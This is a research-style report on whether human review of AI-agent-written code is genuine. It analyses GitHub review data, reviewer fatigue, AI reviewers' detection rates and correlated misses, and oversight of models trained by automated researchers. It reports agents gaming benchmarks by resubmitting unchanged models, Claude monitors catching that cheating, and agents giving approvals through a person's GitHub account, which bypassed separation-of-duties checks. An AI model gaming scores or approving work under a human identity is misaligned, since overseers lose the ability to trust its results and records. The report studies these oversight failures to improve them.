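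*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when 37 students reviewed six Java patches. Priority labels on the patches changed how long the students took and where they looked, and they rated high-priority patches as better code even though the researchers controlled for quality. The labels didn't affect whether the students accepted a patch, and the students didn't report being influenced by them. The results need some caution because part of the methods section seems to describe a different experiment, about working with an AI assistant.

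A direct measurement of fatigue would compare how many known faults the same people find when fresh and after hours or months of reviewing. Review logs are a weaker substitute. At the company He and colleagues studied, a falling share of changes received written comments, but this could be because reviewers were worn out or because they were short of time. Evans and colleagues showed that a better test is possible in a working hospital by slipping in cases whose answers they already knew. A software company could do the same with planted faults if it could reliably stop them from being merged.

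### Losing the skill and the context

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use, even if the operator is well rested, so a once-experienced operator may no longer be skilled when she is needed. Supervisors also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

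Bainbridge argued from industrial experience, but there is now some evidence from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of patients before the system was introduced and in 22 percent afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

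*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment closer to programming, in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, and the others 67 percent. The experiment measured learning rather than the loss of existing skills, but a reviewer who never learned how a library works will have trouble spotting its misuse.

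Context probably fades sooner than skill. An engineer who wrote the export feature last month remembers why it checks permissions. If agents make every later change, she has to work out the reason from the code each time, and her review comments will gradually become less useful, like those of the reviewers in Czerwonka and colleagues' data who didn't know the files. Reviewing gives her some practice. Braz and colleagues found that people who reviewed more often were better at spotting security flaws, although better engineers may also get asked to review more. The loss of skill could take years to appear, because most of today's senior reviewers learned by writing code.

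## How often changes are approved without examination

People may merge changes that nobody has looked at, as well as changes that a reviewer looked at inattentively. Public repositories show who commented on a change and who approved it. Counts of unexamined changes based on these records are large, but most of them measure something else.

### What a repository records

GitHub, which hosts the projects in these studies, records the account, the version of the code, the state and the time for each approval. It also keeps comments, the results of automated checks and the name of the account that merged the change, but it does not record what anyone read.

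A reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as someone who merges the change without opening it: an account name, a time and no comment. Comments can also suggest a review that didn't happen, since anyone can write "LGTM" (looks good to me) without reading the change.

### Comparing agents' changes with people's

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. It found no recorded review for 20,621 of them, or 61.4 percent, and only automated reviews for another 7,625. A person commented on the remaining 5,350, or 15.9 percent.

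Duma and colleagues counted every change without comments as unreviewed, because they could not identify approvals given without a comment. Even as a measure of how often changes receive no comments, 61.4 percent means little without the same figure for changes written by people. The fairest comparison uses only repositories where the dataset includes changes by both agents and people.

| In the same repositories | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
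|---|---|---|
| All changes | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 2,781 | 1,924 |
| Automated review only | 3,939 | 1,932 |
| Human review only | 552 | 920 |
| Human and automated review | 2,344 | 798 |

People were about equally likely to take part in reviewing a change whether an agent or a human wrote it. Combining the two rows with a human reviewer gives 2,896 of 9,616 agent-authored changes (30.1 percent) and 1,718 of 5,574 human-authored changes (30.8 percent). About 29 percent of agent-authored changes had no recorded review, compared with 35 percent of human-authored changes.

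The headline figure is so much higher because of the other repositories. They contain 23,980 agent-authored changes (33,596 − 9,616), of which 17,840, or 74 percent, had no recorded review. Duma and colleagues had no human-authored changes from these repositories to compare, so we can't tell whether people there review each other's work any more often. Many could be one-person projects with no one else to review changes. The count also doesn't separate merged changes from abandoned ones, which do no harm if unreviewed because they never enter the codebase.

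Even if people review agent-written and human-written changes equally often, they may not examine them equally closely. Duma and colleagues used text rules to classify the human comments. On agent-written changes, 26 percent were instructions to an AI tool, compared with less than 2 percent on human-written ones. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated systems, changes with a human reviewer received an average of 1.4 human comments if an agent wrote them and 2.4 if a person did. The real difference in scrutiny is probably smaller, because an instruction can reflect a problem the reviewer found in the code, for example when they tell Copilot to fix a crash on empty tables. Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

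### When the only reviewer is the person who asked

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, mainly analysed what developers have written about review, but they also collected data from GitHub. They drew 3,000 projects from a public dataset of repositories where both agents and people submit changes, and downloaded the full pull request history, up to February 2026, of the 2,860 they could still find. For each project they calculated the shares of merged changes by who had taken part in the review, then averaged those shares across projects.

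| Who took part in the review | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agent-authored and human-authored changes again receive human review at similar rates, but agent-authored changes receive independent review less often. Someone other than the author or the person who invoked the agent took part in reviewing 25.4 percent of agent-authored changes and 48 percent of human-authored ones. Among changes that had any human review, the shares were 39 and 69 percent.

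Agarwal and colleagues point out that the conclusion reverses if we treat the agent as the author. The person who invoked the agent then counts as an independent reviewer, and the share of agents' changes with such a reviewer rises to 65.5 percent, compared with 48 percent for people's changes.

The person who invoked the agent is likely to be a weaker reviewer than a colleague, because she is badly placed to notice a mistake in her own request. In a hypothetical example with invented rates, ten changes contain a coding slip and ten others faithfully carry out a mistaken request, such as letting every user export customer data. If she finds half of the slips but only one in ten of her own mistakes, she misses 14 of the 20 faults. A colleague who finds half of each kind would miss 10. The whole difference comes from mistakes she doesn't know she made, so reading more slowly would do little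 to reduce it.

Independent review spreads knowledge of the code. It also stops any one person from altering a product alone, whether through carelessness or malice, a safeguard auditors call separation of duties. An AI agent can't provide this safeguard because it works for the person whose changes need checking.

When Agarwal and colleagues pooled the merged changes from all projects, the share of agent-authored changes with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 12 percent in February 2026, while the share for human-authored changes stayed near 14 percent. The 12 percent figure is far below the 34.5 percent in the table, partly because the table covers the whole period and partly because it gives small projects as much weight as large ones. If one project leaves 100 of its 1,000 changes unreviewed and another leaves all of its 10, the pooled rate is 11 percent,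 but the average of the two projects' rates is 55 percent. In every month, the median project merged almost nothing without human review, so a minority of projects accounts for most of the unreviewed changes.

Independent review grew only modestly over the same period. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real if more changes get a reviewer while each reviewer becomes less thorough, as research on automation bias would lead us to expect.

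Projects that merge some changes without review seem to choose which ones. In these projects, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests had no human reviewer, compared with 25 percent of agents' bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the projects are judging risk. If so, reviewing tests less often is questionable, because an agent that misunderstood the request can write tests that confirm the misunderstanding.

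### Merges without revisions or outside approval

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read the histories of 364 merged changes written by agents. In 288 of them (79.1 percent), the agent made no revisions in response to a reviewer and no reviewer edited the code. The agent revised its work after feedback in 28 cases, a reviewer edited the code in another 28, and the remaining 20 were unclear. If people examined agents' changes closely, we might expect them to ask for corrections fairly often.

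This doesn't mean that 79 percent went in unread, because a correct change needs no revision. Peralta and colleagues also say that they removed changes without any human comments before drawing their sample. (They describe some rejected changes in the sample as having no comments, so the filter may not have caught everything.)

The result also depends heavily on the agent. OpenAI's Codex wrote 167 of the 364 changes, and 165 of those had no feedback loop, compared with 11 of the 49 by GitHub's Copilot. Without Codex, the overall share with no feedback loop falls to 62 percent. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Codex pull request comes from the developer's own account, while a Copilot pull request comes from a bot account. This may explain the difference, because a Codex user could have asked for several corrections before the pull request existed, and none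 of them would appear in its history.

Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, also report little visible discussion. Of 6,819 accepted changes by four agents, only 1,501, or 22 percent, had review comments. On average, developers accepted about 74 percent of agents' changes without modifying them. Developers who had contributed less to a project were more likely to merge an agent's change without running any automated checks.

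Qi and colleagues studied only changes meant to make software run faster, which let them test whether the changes worked. Of the 625 changes that projects merged, 28 percent had an approval from an account other than the one that opened the pull request. The share was 1 percent among the 480 rejected changes, as expected, since people seldom approve a change and then reject it. The 28 percent figure may overstate independent approval, because if a bot account opened the pull request, the approval could have come from the person who gave the agent its task.

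Developers merged 306 changes made by their own agents, 209 of them within an hour. Of those 209, 97 percent contain no human text. The owner of an audio project merged one 19-line change after four minutes. It was supposed to store the result of a calculation for reuse, but the new code never set the field it needed to recognise the stored result, so the program often repeated the calculation.

Qi and colleagues then rebuilt 30 merged changes and measured their speed. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three were faster but by less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 altered the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample included only changes that were practical to build and run, so these proportions may not hold for the other merged changes. Even a careful reader could have missed many of the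 failures, because speed is hard to judge without measuring it. The results are therefore good evidence that people merge changes without checking the claimed speedup, but weaker evidence that they do so without reading the code.

### Approvals that agents submit as people

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung (2026) analysed 29,585 pull requests involving five coding tools. Merges were almost always authorised through human accounts, even with the tools whose agents had started at least 96 percent of the work. However, an account name doesn't prove that a person made the decision.

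*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes approvals given without human review at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of its security controls, and planned to show the auditor that someone other than the author had approved every change. Manji, who leads the three-person engineering team, was also running many agent sessions at once through a personal GitHub account. Some of these sessions reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted the approvals.

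From 3 October 2026, GitHub enforced the approval rule without interruption. Over the next two weeks, the team merged 263 changes into the main codebase, not counting automatic dependency updates, and every one had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them, or 27 percent, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also showed signs that an agent had helped write them. GitHub's records don't distinguish these changes from ones that two people worked on and checked.

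We can't call these 71 changes unexamined, because Manji decided on some of them personally and had an agent pass on the approval. Manji left other decisions to the agents but kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now find out how many of the approvals reflect a person's judgement.

The two engineers' accounts approved the other 192 changes, but these approvals also don't clearly show how closely the engineers examined the changes. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and made the decision. Even a diligent engineer working this way could miss whatever the agents overlooked. This engineer rated their agreement that they had read and understood every changed line at 3 out of 5, and the other engineer gave a 4. The first engineer also approved two changes on condition that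 someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix.

This was one small team over two weeks, and the engineers were answering questions from their own manager. But the same confusion can arise wherever agents work through people's accounts, and outside researchers would be unlikely to notice it. Studies that treat comments as the sign of review miss people who read without commenting, and those that rely on account names may credit people with approvals that agents gave. These errors push estimates in opposite directions, but nobody knows how large either is, so they may not cancel out.

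Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and requiring an approval from a listed person whose account no agent can use. GitHub already has a related rule for its own coding agent that approval from the person who requested the work doesn't count towards the required reviews. A team that enforced both measures would know that an independent person had approved a change, but not whether that person had read it.

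### Telling a quick approval from a rubber stamp

The most direct test for rubber-stamping is the one Evans and colleagues used on radiologists. A team would plant known faults in the ordinary review queue, block anyone from merging them and count how many the reviewers catch. The faults should be obvious, such as an export function that plainly returns the wrong column, because a reviewer who approves one probably hasn't read the code. Reviewers may well miss subtler faults even when they read the code. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, people found only 21 percent of the unchecked quantities on a first reading.

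Even careful readers miss some obvious faults, so the team also needs a baseline. It could give the same changes to other colleagues who have plenty of time and know that they are taking a test. If everyone either reads carefully or doesn't read at all, then

share of reviews that were careful = share of faults caught in the queue / share caught in the test.

Suppose people catch 90 percent of the faults in the test, and reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted faults, or 60 percent, in the queue. Then about two-thirds of the reviews were careful. With only 40 planted faults, the plausible range for the true share is about 50 to 84 percent from sampling error alone. The team would also have to plant faults sparingly, because people find a larger share of targets when targets are common. A queue full of planted faults would make the reviewers look more careful than they normally are.

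Reading time is easier to collect but harder to interpret. At the commonly recommended limit of 300 lines an hour, a 600-line change takes two hours to read. Someone who approves it 40 seconds after it appears can't have read it in that time, but she may have read it earlier while working with the agent, or she may be renewing an approval after an update that didn't alter the change. One of Manji's engineers said that such renewals took almost no effort. A long delay is even weaker evidence of reading, because the change may have been waiting for review. Manji therefore advises teams to record when a change is ready for review and to measure active reviewing separately from waiting.

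A review tool could also log how long each file stays on the screen. That would expose approvals of files that nobody opened, but it wouldn't show whether reviewers understood the files they opened. The owner of the audio project merged the faulty change after four minutes, which is just long enough to read 19 lines at 300 lines an hour.

If people merged or rejected pull requests without looking at them, the merged changes should resemble the rejected ones. Qi and colleagues compared changes that people had merged or rejected without writing anything. For Codex, deletions typically made up 32 percent of the changed lines in merged changes and 21 percent in rejected ones. Copilot's changes showed a similar gap, but Devin's did not. Perhaps reviewers did look, and preferred changes that removed code to ones that added more. But the merged changes also tended to come from projects that accept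 more of agents' work in general, which could explain part of the difference.

A team that doesn't want to plant faults could ask a second person to reread random samples of changes approved without comment and changes that received comments. If the second reader finds obvious faults in 20 of 100 changes approved without comment but in only 5 of 100 with comments, many of the approvals without comment were probably careless. The changes in the two samples would have to be similar in size and risk, because people tend to comment on difficult changes, which are likely to have more faults to begin with.

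## What automated reviewers can take over

An automated reviewer reads the fortieth change of the day as closely as the first. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested AI reviewers on bugs from the histories of real projects, and the best model took about ten minutes and $2.97 per review. Most teams could afford that for every change. How much human work an automated reviewer replaces depends on what it misses and on how many of its comments people have to check.

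### From pull request to comments

In that study, the researchers gave the model the pull request's title and description, the changed lines and a copy of the whole codebase, but didn't tell it that there was a bug. Simpler tools send only the changed lines. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk about the reviewer that OpenAI runs on all its internal pull requests, reports that access to the whole codebase worked significantly better. This makes sense, since some faults, such as needless duplication, don't show in the changed lines alone.

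The model then works in a loop. It takes an action, such as opening a file or searching for every call to a function, reads the result and chooses the next action. Reading and searching made up 75 percent of the steps and running code only 8 percent, so automated review, like human review, is mostly reading. When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file. They opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of runs, commented on it in 80.2 percent and identified the bug in 56.2 percent. In one example from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model accepted a faulty condition because it was described as working as intended in both a code comment and the pull request's description.

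Next, the model selects which possible bugs to report and ranks them by severity. A strict filter saves the reader time but discards some real bugs. When the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a comprehensive list instead of only the important findings, the average number of findings rose from about 3.1 to 4.6, and the share of bugs among its top five findings rose by 5.3 percentage points. Some products combine the review with other checks. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a model that scores a coding agent's work in progress and can make the agent start again. A review agent later comments on the code, and another agent tests the changed behaviour.

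Automated reviewers usually present their findings as comments on particular lines of code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations that began with such comments in 300 open-source projects. When AI agents reviewed code written by people, 88 percent of their comments pointed out a weakness and proposed a fix without asking anything, compared with 31 percent of human reviewers' comments on such code. Human reviewers used another 31 percent of their comments to try to understand the change, for example by asking why the author had removed something. Agents seldom asked such questions, so they seem to take over the search for defects but not much of the discussion about whether a change is a good idea.

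### Commenting and approving

If an automated reviewer can only comment, a person may still catch what it misses, but if it can approve changes on its own, those misses go into the codebase. False alarms also matter more when it can block a merge, because they delay sound changes or push authors to rewrite working code.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *CR-Bench-v2* that review agents should assist people, not decide what gets merged. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* would allow merging without human review only for narrow changes that can do little harm. CodeRabbit already works roughly this way. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for human review, people review that engineer's changes until the engineer's record improves.

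When one agent writes a change, another reviews it and a system merges it automatically, it is unclear who is accountable. In LeadDev's survey, 48 percent of respondents would hold the person who requested the change accountable, and 14 percent the person who approved it.

### How many faults they find

Published detection rates vary widely. Pereira and colleagues traced 174 known defects in Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them, and the best AI reviewers detected about a third. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that current tools found about 40 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9 percent of the bugs, counting only its top five findings for each change.

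Much of the gap seems to come from the age of the models. GPT-5-mini found 33.7 percent of the defects in Pereira and colleagues' study. In the study that tested Opus 5, GPT-5-mini found 33.4 percent of the most comparable bugs, those that developers had discovered only after merging. The two studies used different set-ups, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that their bugs were about equally hard to find. Between February and July 2026, the detection rate rose from 47.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9 percent with Opus 5, so a rate measured in 2025 is a poor guide to a current tool.

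The newest figure may still be too high for many workplaces. On two large private codebases, detection fell by up to 25.5 percent. Only 22.8 percent of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects. Agents also did worse on large, mixed changes, which tired reviewers would most like to hand over.

Human reviewers in the study were better than agents at finding maintainability problems and worse at finding severe bugs. This may not justify dividing the work that way, because the researchers took half of the bugs from comments people made during review and half from problems reported after the merge. Users rarely report that code is hard to maintain, so most of the maintainability problems in such a collection will be ones that a human reviewer caught.

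### False alarms and ignored comments

CriticGPT, the AI critic that outperformed contractors in OpenAI's 2024 experiment, also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it made fewer false reports than it made alone. OpenAI has since built a reviewer that can search a codebase and run code, and has tuned it to avoid false alarms even if it misses more bugs. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), this reviewer checks more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments.

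Independent evidence is less favorable. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5 percent of those made by people. Because the AI reviewers made over three times as many suggestions, projects adopted about 14,500 from each group. But code authors received about five unadopted suggestions for every adopted one from AI reviewers, compared with fewer than one from people.

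Not all of the unadopted suggestions were wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 that had drawn a reply and found that 28.7 percent were incorrect. In another 24 percent, the author had applied a different fix, so the comment may well have been useful. At least 85 percent of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended after the first comment, so we don't know how many of the ignored suggestions were mistaken. It is also easier to ignore a bot than a colleague whose approval you need. The data end in November 2025, and newer tools may do better.

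A team that judges an automated reviewer by how sensible its comments are could also easily believe that it catches most bugs when it doesn't. Pereira and colleagues had other AI models judge each comment. The models rated 78 percent of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1 percent of the known defects.

### Two reviewers who miss the same things

Suppose a human reviewer misses a share m₁ of defects and an automated reviewer misses a share m₂. The share that both miss is

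m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the misses are independent and positive if the two tend to miss the same defects. If m₁ is 0.5 and m₂ is 0.4, independent reviewers together miss 20 defects in 100. If ρ is 0.5, they miss about 32. The automated reviewer then catches only 18 of the 50 defects that the person missed, instead of 30.

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have nothing in common, because some defects are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all defects are easy and half are hard, and each of two reviewers misses 20 percent of the easy ones and 80 percent of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses half of all defects. Even if neither influences the other, both miss the same 34 percent of defects, rather than the 25 percent expected if their misses were uncorrelated. This is a correlation (ρ) of 0.36.

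*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* allows a rough estimate of how correlated people's and agents' misses are. People had caught 50 percent of the bugs in its dataset before the merge, Opus 5 caught 71.9 percent, and at least one of them caught 82.1 percent. The remaining 17.9 percent were missed by both, compared with 14 percent if their misses had been independent, so ρ is about 0.17. That is encouraging, but people caught exactly half of the bugs only because the researchers chose equal numbers from before and after the merge. The dataset also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, many of which are probably hard for both people and agents, so the true correlation is likely to be higher.

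The correlation among AI systems can be much stronger. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same program, but used coding agents instead of programmers. The agents used various models and three programming languages, and 48 versions passed a first round of tests. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

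Having three versions vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the failures had been independent, the average would have been below one. The agents in this experiment wrote code, but reviewers who rely on the same ambiguous specification could also fail together.

Agreement among many agents can be weak evidence. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some told to find objections, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

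### When the author's own model does the review

In LeadDev's CodeRabbit-sponsored survey, 47 percent said agents at their organisations review their own code, though most respondents said people check it too. Kerner also reports that 74 percent always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags. This verification catches false alarms but not faults the tool missed. Only 22 percent said their organisations track escaped defects, so most of the others probably have little idea how many get through.

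Models seem to judge their own work more leniently when they review it in the conversation where they wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how likely their own patches were to be correct. When a model saw a working patch and a broken one in a new conversation, it rated the working one higher about 99 percent of the time. In the original conversation, this fell to 89 to 92 percent, mainly because the models overrated broken patches. Simply telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the bias. A tool may avoid much of the problem by starting a new session for the review.

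It is less clear whether a different model helps. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts generated by Claude. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one such review and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may have come from adding a better reviewer. The study is small, and Song discarded some runs because of problems with the records. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found that combining three reviews by different models helped slightly less than combining three by GPT-5.6 Sol.

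The reviewer's ability may matter more than who wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite the code but not run it.

| Who wrote the solution | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
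| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions but made Claude's worse, fixing three and breaking 13 that had worked. If it had only been able to comment, a person could have rejected the bad advice. The experiment used competition problems, which fully state what the program must do, so it can't show what happens when an engineer's request is unclear and neither model questions it.

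### When it saves human time

Automated review adds to the human workload if people still read everything. Opus 5 produced about 6.3 findings per change in the bug-finding study. At an assumed two minutes each, a person would need about 12.5 minutes to check them. The median change in the study was 189 lines, which takes 38 minutes to read at 300 lines an hour. To break even, the human reviewer would have to skip about a third of the reading. Many companies don't allow that. An earlier LeadDev report found that 57 percent of organisations require people to review all AI-generated code.

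The few direct measurements are not encouraging. The bug-finding study cites an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. It also cites a study of 4,335 pull requests at companies using an automated reviewer. Developers acted on many of the comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average. In one LeadDev survey, 29 percent of respondents said reviews take longer with AI, and 24 percent said they saved time.

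The clearest savings should come from sending the comments to the coding agent before a person sees the change. A false alarm then mostly wastes machine time, although Xiang and colleagues found that it can also lead an agent to break working code. If automated review cut returns in the earlier queueing example from one change in five to one in ten, people would have 8.9 reviews to do a day instead of 10.

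People can also save time by reading code less carefully once a tool has checked it. Whether that is wise depends on the detection rate and the correlation, which most teams haven't measured. Research on automation complacency suggests that some people will do it anyway, and Trębacz lists over-reliance among the risks of OpenAI's reviewer.

### What tests and proofs settle

Running code can settle questions that people and AI reviewers would otherwise have to answer by reading it, but only for the inputs tested. All 48 programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment had passed 200 random tests, but then failed an average of 387 times in a million tests. A program with that failure rate has a 93 percent chance of passing 200 random tests. Having a 95 percent chance of seeing it fail would take about 7,700 tests.

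Someone also has to know the right answer to each test. Ron and colleagues had a reference program to compare against, which a team writing new software normally lacks. *Aletheia* (2026) notes that automatically generated tests often have poor coverage, and that it is hard to specify what they should check in open-ended tasks. Tests are still very useful for catching known faults. Jain (2026), in *How to Kill the Code Review*, recommends turning feedback that reviewers keep repeating into automatic checks.

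Formal verification can show that code meets its specification for every input. Someone writes the specification in a precise mathematical language, and an agent can write the proof that the code satisfies it. People don't need to read the proof, because a proof-checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow. The guarantee still depends on the checker itself and on any assumptions about the hardware, the compiler and outside libraries. Within those limits, a proof is a far more reliable way to show that the code meets its specification than any human review.

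A proof that code meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, an agent could prove that an export button always produces a complete and correctly formatted file, but if the specification doesn't mention permissions, the button could still let any user download customer data.

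AI can help look for such gaps, but an agent working from an unclear request may make the same mistake in both the code and the specification, and the proof will still succeed. Someone who knows what the software is for has to compare the specification with what users need.

Checking a specification is usually less work than reading all the code, because the specification can leave out how the program achieves its result. But it isn't necessarily easy. In the earlier experiment, programmers missed about half of the incorrect postconditions, which are only small pieces of a specification. Much ordinary business software has no formal specification, and some requirements, such as making a screen easy to use, are very hard to express in one.

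## Reviewing models built with automated research

Nobody has a specification of honesty precise enough to prove that a language model meets it, so reviewers have to look for evidence of how the model behaves. They will find little in its weights, because a habit such as flattering users depends on how a great many weights act together in a particular conversation.

Reviewers look at how the developer made the model, how the model behaves and why the developer thinks it is safe to release. The times in this table assume people read 300 lines of code an hour, one training example a minute and 250 words of ordinary text a minute. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word.

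| Material | What it can reveal | Example of human reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Bugs, forbidden data sources, rewards for the wrong behaviour | 10 hours for 3,000 lines |
| Training data | Wrong labels, private information, examples copied from a test | 40 hours for 2,400 examples, 5,000 hours for 300,000 |
| Evaluation results | Known kinds of failure, lost abilities | An hour or two for the scores, much longer to check the tests |
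| Samples of behaviour | Failures that nobody wrote a test for | 50 hours for a transcript of a million tokens |
| Written risk assessment | Gaps in the argument for release | A day for 200 pages, much longer to check the evidence |

People can understand training data, but there is usually too much of it to read. Tülu 3, a published recipe for training open models, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers with one marked as better. A much smaller set can sometimes do a similar job. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied AI agents that devise and test ways of training models to behave better. In one experiment, an agent used about 2,400 examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on ten kinds of misbehaviour. One person could read those examples in a week, but would see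 only what the developer tried to teach, which may differ from what the model learned. An example in which a model politely insists that Canberra is the capital of Australia looks harmless, yet a model trained on many like it might start contradicting users who are right. A human researcher and an AI agent in the study both anticipated this and added examples in which the user's claim was true.

Reviewers can easily misread a score if they don't check what it measures. A chart in Anthropic's summary of the study shows automated researchers closing 85 percent of the gap between a model's honesty score and a perfect one, and human researchers closing 20 percent. The 20 percent is the average of proposals by six people, who couldn't test and revise their ideas. The 85 percent is an average across several runs, and Claude made more than 150 attempts in one of them. Anthropic also says that Claude's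 best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead. A reviewer could discover all this in a few minutes, but only by asking which results the chart compares.

In the risk assessment, the developer explains why the evidence is sufficient. A reviewer might notice, for example, that the developer claims the model can safely work unattended for a week but supports this only with tests lasting a few minutes. However, the assessment relies on the other materials, so a careful reading won't reveal a mistake in the underlying test results.

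### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind this figure, so the figure itself relies on review delegated to models.

A modest error by the raters could greatly inflate the share of work that Claude appears to lead. If they wrongly credited Claude with leading a tenth of the work that people led, and made no other mistakes, a true share of 18 percent would appear as 26 percent. But that error rate can't have been constant, because the same raters would then have reported at least 10 percent in February. Rating errors could explain much of the increase only if the raters became more likely to credit Claude or the work became harder to classify.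 The second is quite possible, since it is hard to say who led a project when a person and an agent have exchanged ideas for days. People could test this by rating a random sample of the work themselves before seeing the models' ratings.

### Checking the tests instead of the methods

Chen and colleagues assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or giving in to a user's false belief. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They proposed 1,601 methods in total. A person who spent half an hour on each write-up would need about 800 hours to read them all.

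The researchers focused much of their own checking on the benchmarks. Before accepting one, they inspected roughly 25 of its questions and 25 of the model's responses by hand. They checked that the answer key was right, that the benchmark differed from the others, and that a bad response showed the misbehaviour rather than just a misunderstanding of the question. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on and one that the agents never saw, for a total of 40 to 60 benchmarks. At two minutes per question or response, inspecting 50 benchmarks would take about 83 hours.

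Those 83 hours would be the same whether the agents tried a hundred methods or ten thousand, so this is a promising way to keep human work from growing with machine output. But inspecting 25 questions is a light check. If 5 percent of the answers in a benchmark's key were wrong, a sample of 25 would include none of them about 28 percent of the time.

Claude models did most of the remaining checking. One monitor read the code for each method before it ran, to check that the agent hadn't used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the agent's short paper describing the method. The agent had to write this paper before seeing any results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A separate program scored the trained model. Finally, a monitor searched the records of the agents' work for cheating and found it in 39 cases, or 2.4 percent. In most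 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reported as its best.

The 2.4 percent figure includes only cheating that the monitor recognised, and a Claude monitor may have the same blind spots as a Claude researcher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

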